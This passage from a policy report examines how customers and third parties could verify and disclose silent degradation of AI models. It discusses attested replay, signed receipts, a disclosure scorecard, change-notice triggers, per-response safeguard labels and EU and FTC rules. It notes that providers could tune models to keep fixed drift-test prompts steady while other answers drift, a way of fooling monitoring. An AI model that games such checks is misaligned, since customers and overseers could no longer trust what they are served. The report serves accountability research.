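Replay needs the weights, the hidden prompt and the seed, which a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic will not give to its customers. It could give them to a third party that both sides trust. The third party could work on the provider's premises, or run its software in an attested environment that releases only the verdict. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attestation in a different setting, to let grant applicants check how a model assessed them without learning enough to game it. Attestation's reliability still depends on the hardware, its maker and an up-to-date list of approved software.

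In one workable arrangement, the provider would publish a hash of its whole configuration, including the routing rules and any steering. With each answer, it would return a signed receipt containing hashes of the request, the answer, the seed and the configuration. The receipt would stop the provider from later changing its account of what it served, although, as Song objects, it is only a statement by the party under suspicion. A customer who doubted an answer could take it to the verifier with the receipt, and the verifier would check that the weights and prompts matched the published hash, replay the answer, and report whether it passed.

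This would work much better than random sampling against degradation aimed at one topic. A verifier who chose answers at random would rarely have found one weakened by the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, but AI developers who suspected that their answers had been weakened would have brought those answers to her. The provider also couldn't improve an answer after learning of the challenge, because the customer would already have it.

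The verifier would read the configuration as well as replay answers. If the configuration included a rule that weakened help with AI research, every replay would still pass, and only someone who had read the rule could compare it with what the provider had told its customers. The verifier could do this without publishing the rule's exact wording, since publishing it would help people evade the rule.

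Zero-knowledge proofs protect the weights without a third party, but they can leak information indirectly. Song points out that if rounding occasionally prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, the failures depend on the model's hidden activity, so someone who sent enough requests could learn about that activity. A proof's size and arrival time can also leak information, so a careful provider would have to make both independent of its secrets.

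A model with a weakness trained into its weights would pass every check in the table, since it is the model the provider committed to. Commitments could still help an evaluator compare it with an earlier version. If the provider had published a hash of each checkpoint during training, it could prove that the earlier version it gave the evaluator was a checkpoint saved before it added the weakness, not a weaker model made for the audit.

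## What should providers disclose, and who could check it?

A proof that a provider served its published configuration helps customers only if they know what that configuration does. Such proofs are still mostly research projects, so customers rely on providers' changelogs, system cards and terms of service. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much an outsider can learn from these documents.

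### What companies document

The scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether a customer can request a version that won't change and whether the changelog covers changes in behaviour as well as new models. One rater answered them for nine developers, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then audited the evidence for each score, but nobody scored the developers a second time, so we don't know how often two raters would disagree.

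The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8, although Meta limited access to its API during parts of the study, which made some questions hard to answer. The scores measure documentation, so a company could do well and still serve an erratic model. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
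|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| A full list of the snapshots that its aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety document that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of the model served | 0 of 9 |

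Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but outsiders can't connect the results to the model they are using. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. A customer who gets a lower score than OpenAI did therefore can't tell whether the model has got worse or OpenAI tested a different version.

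Anthropic came closest to making this connection. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

Chatbot users get even less information. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot is answering, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. The gap already existed in 2023, when OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick assured developers, "The API does not just change without us telling you." Willison (2023) noted in *Logan Kilpatrick (OpenAI)* that this assurance didn't mention ChatGPT.

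Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosting companies on four questions. Six got three points and Fireworks got two. Two hosts show that better disclosure is feasible. Together AI publishes the numerical precision of each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, so an evaluator can request the same one months later. Abraham and Bucknall write that the evaluator can then verify that the two deployments are identical, but this assumes that Replicate runs the deployment that the hash identifies, which only something like attestation could establish.

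### Permission to test

Outsiders can check a company's claims only if they are allowed to test its models, and Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting such tests. Cohere has the clearest restriction, prohibiting use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking.

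The figure of six therefore depends on a broad reading of five companies' terms. Researchers have published many tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which suggests that these companies rarely use the clauses against academics. But a vague clause can still discourage a cautious university lawyer from approving a test. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor.

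Providers with good documentation aren't always open to testing. Cohere earned the largest share of the points available to it, 62.9%. Together AI, the only host to publish its precision settings, also prohibits benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. The notice should come after the test, because a provider that knew about an audit in advance could give the auditor better service. The rule against commercial aims would probably exclude AI Stupid Level, which sells a routing service alongside its free tracker. It might also exclude a company that tests an endpoint it pays for, which is harder to justify because customers are often the only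 people with access to the affected requests. The protection would also have to stop providers from closing a tester's account.

### Which changes deserve a notice?

Existing rules often require companies to report "material" or "substantial" changes without specifying what counts as one. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability:** if a change moves benchmark scores or refusals by more than a set amount, or introduces a dangerous ability, the provider evaluates the model again in full.
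- **Behavioural drift:** if the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount, the provider updates its documentation.
- **Component change:** if the provider modifies a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, reasoning budget or tokenizer, it records this in a log within a fixed period.

They leave the amounts open, since these depend on which behaviours people care about. The component trigger would have covered Claude Code's lower reasoning effort and its limit on response length in spring 2026, and probably also the change that contained the reasoning bug. The log entry for that change would have described only the effect Anthropic intended, but it would have pointed users whose sessions became forgetful after March 26 to a likely cause.

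The component trigger would not have covered the compiler fault of 2025, because nobody at Anthropic had chosen to change how the model picked tokens. The drift trigger might have covered it, if Anthropic had tested the model on every type of chip it used. The list of components also omits numerical precision, so a host that moved from 16-bit to 4-bit weights would have to report the change only if it affected scores or answers enough. Chip type and numerical precision both belong on the list, since providers change them deliberately and can easily record the changes. None of the triggers would apply to a reseller that had served a cheap substitute since it opened, because nothing would have changed.

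Providers would have many updates to disclose. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article based on research by the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, notes that leading companies released a handful of new models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times. The article classifies 143 changelogs from five developers and rates 61.1% of the updates as potentially increasing systemic risk, for example by adding features or reaching more users. It proposes requiring a full risk assessment for updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simpler assessment or none.

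Exempting minor changes is sensible for dangerous capabilities but would work poorly for quality. The limit on response length was a small adjustment to a developer tool, so it might have been exempt, yet it made the output worse. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without noticing the decline, so a provider's own view of which changes are minor isn't reliable either.

A provider could keep the burden manageable by logging every component change, running a cheap drift test after each one, and paying for a large benchmark only when the test detects a change in behavior. Each log entry takes a few minutes, and the cheapest drift tests cost a few dollars a year. A benchmark that can detect a loss of half a percentage point needs about 20,000 questions, so requiring one for every edited line of a prompt would be a heavy burden. Chauvin thinks small changes are fine if providers disclose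 them, because users can then check whether their own applications still work.

The drift threshold would be hard to set. If it were too low, an endpoint as unstable as DeepInfra's Kimi K2 was in November 2025 would produce a notice almost every time anyone checked it, and people would stop reading the notices. Providers could also tune their models to keep answers to the fixed prompts steady while other answers drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, though they accept that neither would fully solve the problem. They also expect providers to resist the extra costs and loss of flexibility, but point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices are already subject to rules on reporting changes.

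### Changelogs, incident pages and labels on answers

A changelog informs only the people who read it. Together AI publicly announced its January 2026 Mistral switch, but Chauvin still calls it silent because a program that requested the old model started getting answers from the new one.

Users can learn from an incident page that a fault was real and when it happened, so a researcher who used Claude in August 2025 can decide which results to repeat. But the provider has to find the fault before it can publish that information. In April 2026, before Anthropic had explained the problems with Claude Code, some users complained that the company's response had made them feel "gaslit", according to Fortune (2026).

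A label on each response can inform exactly the people affected. Since Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's hidden limits visible, the API has returned a category for each declined request, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models). If the customer has set up a fallback, the response also names the substitute model, marks the switch and lists every attempt. An organisation can therefore count how many of its own requests the safeguard diverted, whereas under the original policy it had only Anthropic's estimate for all traffic.

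Customers can still misread these labels. After one fallback, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour. Those later answers have no handoff marker because no model declined them. The model name and the list of attempts still show the switch. If a classifier interrupts an answer mid-stream, the response has already named the original model, so a program that reads only that first name will record the wrong model.

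The labels also depend on how the customer reaches the model. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model produced each answer. But according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect's automatic fallback works only through Anthropic's own API. When the evaluator uses Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's service, Inspect ignores the fallback setting and displays a warning.

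The next table compares what each kind of notice would reveal if the provider were honest about everything except the degradation.

| Degradation | Changelog | Incident page | Label on each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a model that is worse at the customer's task | The new model | Nothing | The new model, if the label names the snapshot |
| Claude Code's limit on response length | The new instruction, but not the harm | The harm, once Anthropic found it | Nothing, unless the label identifies the system prompt |
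| The compiler fault of 2025 | At most the change to token selection that exposed it, but not the harm | The fault, once Anthropic found it | Nothing |
| The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 | The policy, but not the affected answers | Nothing | The affected answers |
| A reseller's cheap substitute | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because the reseller writes the label |

A provider could make the label more useful by adding a version number for its whole configuration and changing it with every edit to a prompt, router or default setting. Customers who noticed worse answers could then check whether the number had changed at the same time. Publishing the number would give attackers little help, because it would not expose the content of any prompt or safeguard.

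### The case for keeping safeguards quiet

Attackers benefit from labels that show when a safeguard has acted, as Anthropic argued when explaining why it had hidden the Fable 5 limits. Publishing the classifier's exact rules would help them even more, and a provider can reasonably keep those secret. It is harder to say whether the provider should also hide the fact that a safeguard has acted on a particular answer.

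Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests to discourage probing. It normally doesn't charge when a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, but it does if the request concerned biology or frontier AI development, or tried to extract the model's reasoning. It says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Users whose requests are wrongly flagged in these categories are charged too. Anthropic says it chose categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026.

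That measurement weakens the original case for secrecy, which was partly that it would keep false positives low. By September, the visible safeguard for frontier AI development also had few false positives. The number may be low partly because few people make such requests, and only Anthropic can check it. Visible safeguards still have drawbacks in other fields. Anthropic calls its blocking safeguards "intentionally broad" and doesn't currently recommend Fable models for professional biology research. But a biologist who knows this can use another model, whereas she would have no reason to switch if Fable quietly gave her worse answers.

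### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets documentation, transparency and monitoring duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how developers can report updates. Abraham and Bucknall mainly criticize these rules for not clearly defining which changes count. European Commission guidelines give a rough threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. It doesn't cover many changes to prompts, routers or classifiers, and such changes caused several of the degradations described earlier.

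The European rules also focus on risk. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* explains that the code allows a lighter assessment for some models derived from one the developer has already assessed. It proposes extending this to updates that neither increase a model's abilities nor weaken its safety features. An update that quietly makes a model worse at programming would usually meet both conditions, so rules of this kind may do little for the customers who pay for the model.

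In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. According to *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), from the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A reseller that charges for GPT-5 but serves a small open-weight model would seem to meet this definition easily.

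It is less clear how the ban applies to a company that weakens its own model. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC assumes that consumers expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal could therefore be deceiving them. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

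Under the proposal, a disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and companies couldn't bury it in fine print, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) adds that companies should repeat the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits on Fable 5 in a paragraph of a 319-page system card, which might well have failed this standard. A label on every affected answer would be much more likely to meet it.

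But the FTC's proposal is mainly about ideology. Its examples include a company that alters answers under political pressure or to comply with Colorado's AI law, and it's uncertain how the agency would treat a limit that a company imposed for security. The law firm ZwillGen objects in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The objection has some merit, because developers always train a model toward several goals and there may be no neutral version to compare it with. It applies less to the original Fable 5 policy, because Anthropic had an unmodified model and planned to weaken it for selected requests.

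The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Associated Press, in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), doesn't connect the inquiry with undisclosed losses of quality.

The FTC's proposal generally treats accidental errors caused by technical limitations as less serious than deliberate steering. Customers have turned to private lawsuits instead. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) reports that Isabelo Pascual has filed a proposed class action over Claude Code's problems in March and April 2026. He alleges that Anthropic kept charging full subscription fees while customers got less than they had paid for. An earlier complaint, *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), concerns the marketing of Anthropic's Max subscriptions.

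Pascual's complaint cites problems that Anthropic acknowledged. If such cases succeed, companies that publish frank accounts of their faults will be easier to sue than companies that say nothing. A legal duty to report serious faults would reduce that disadvantage, because the other companies would have to publish accounts too.
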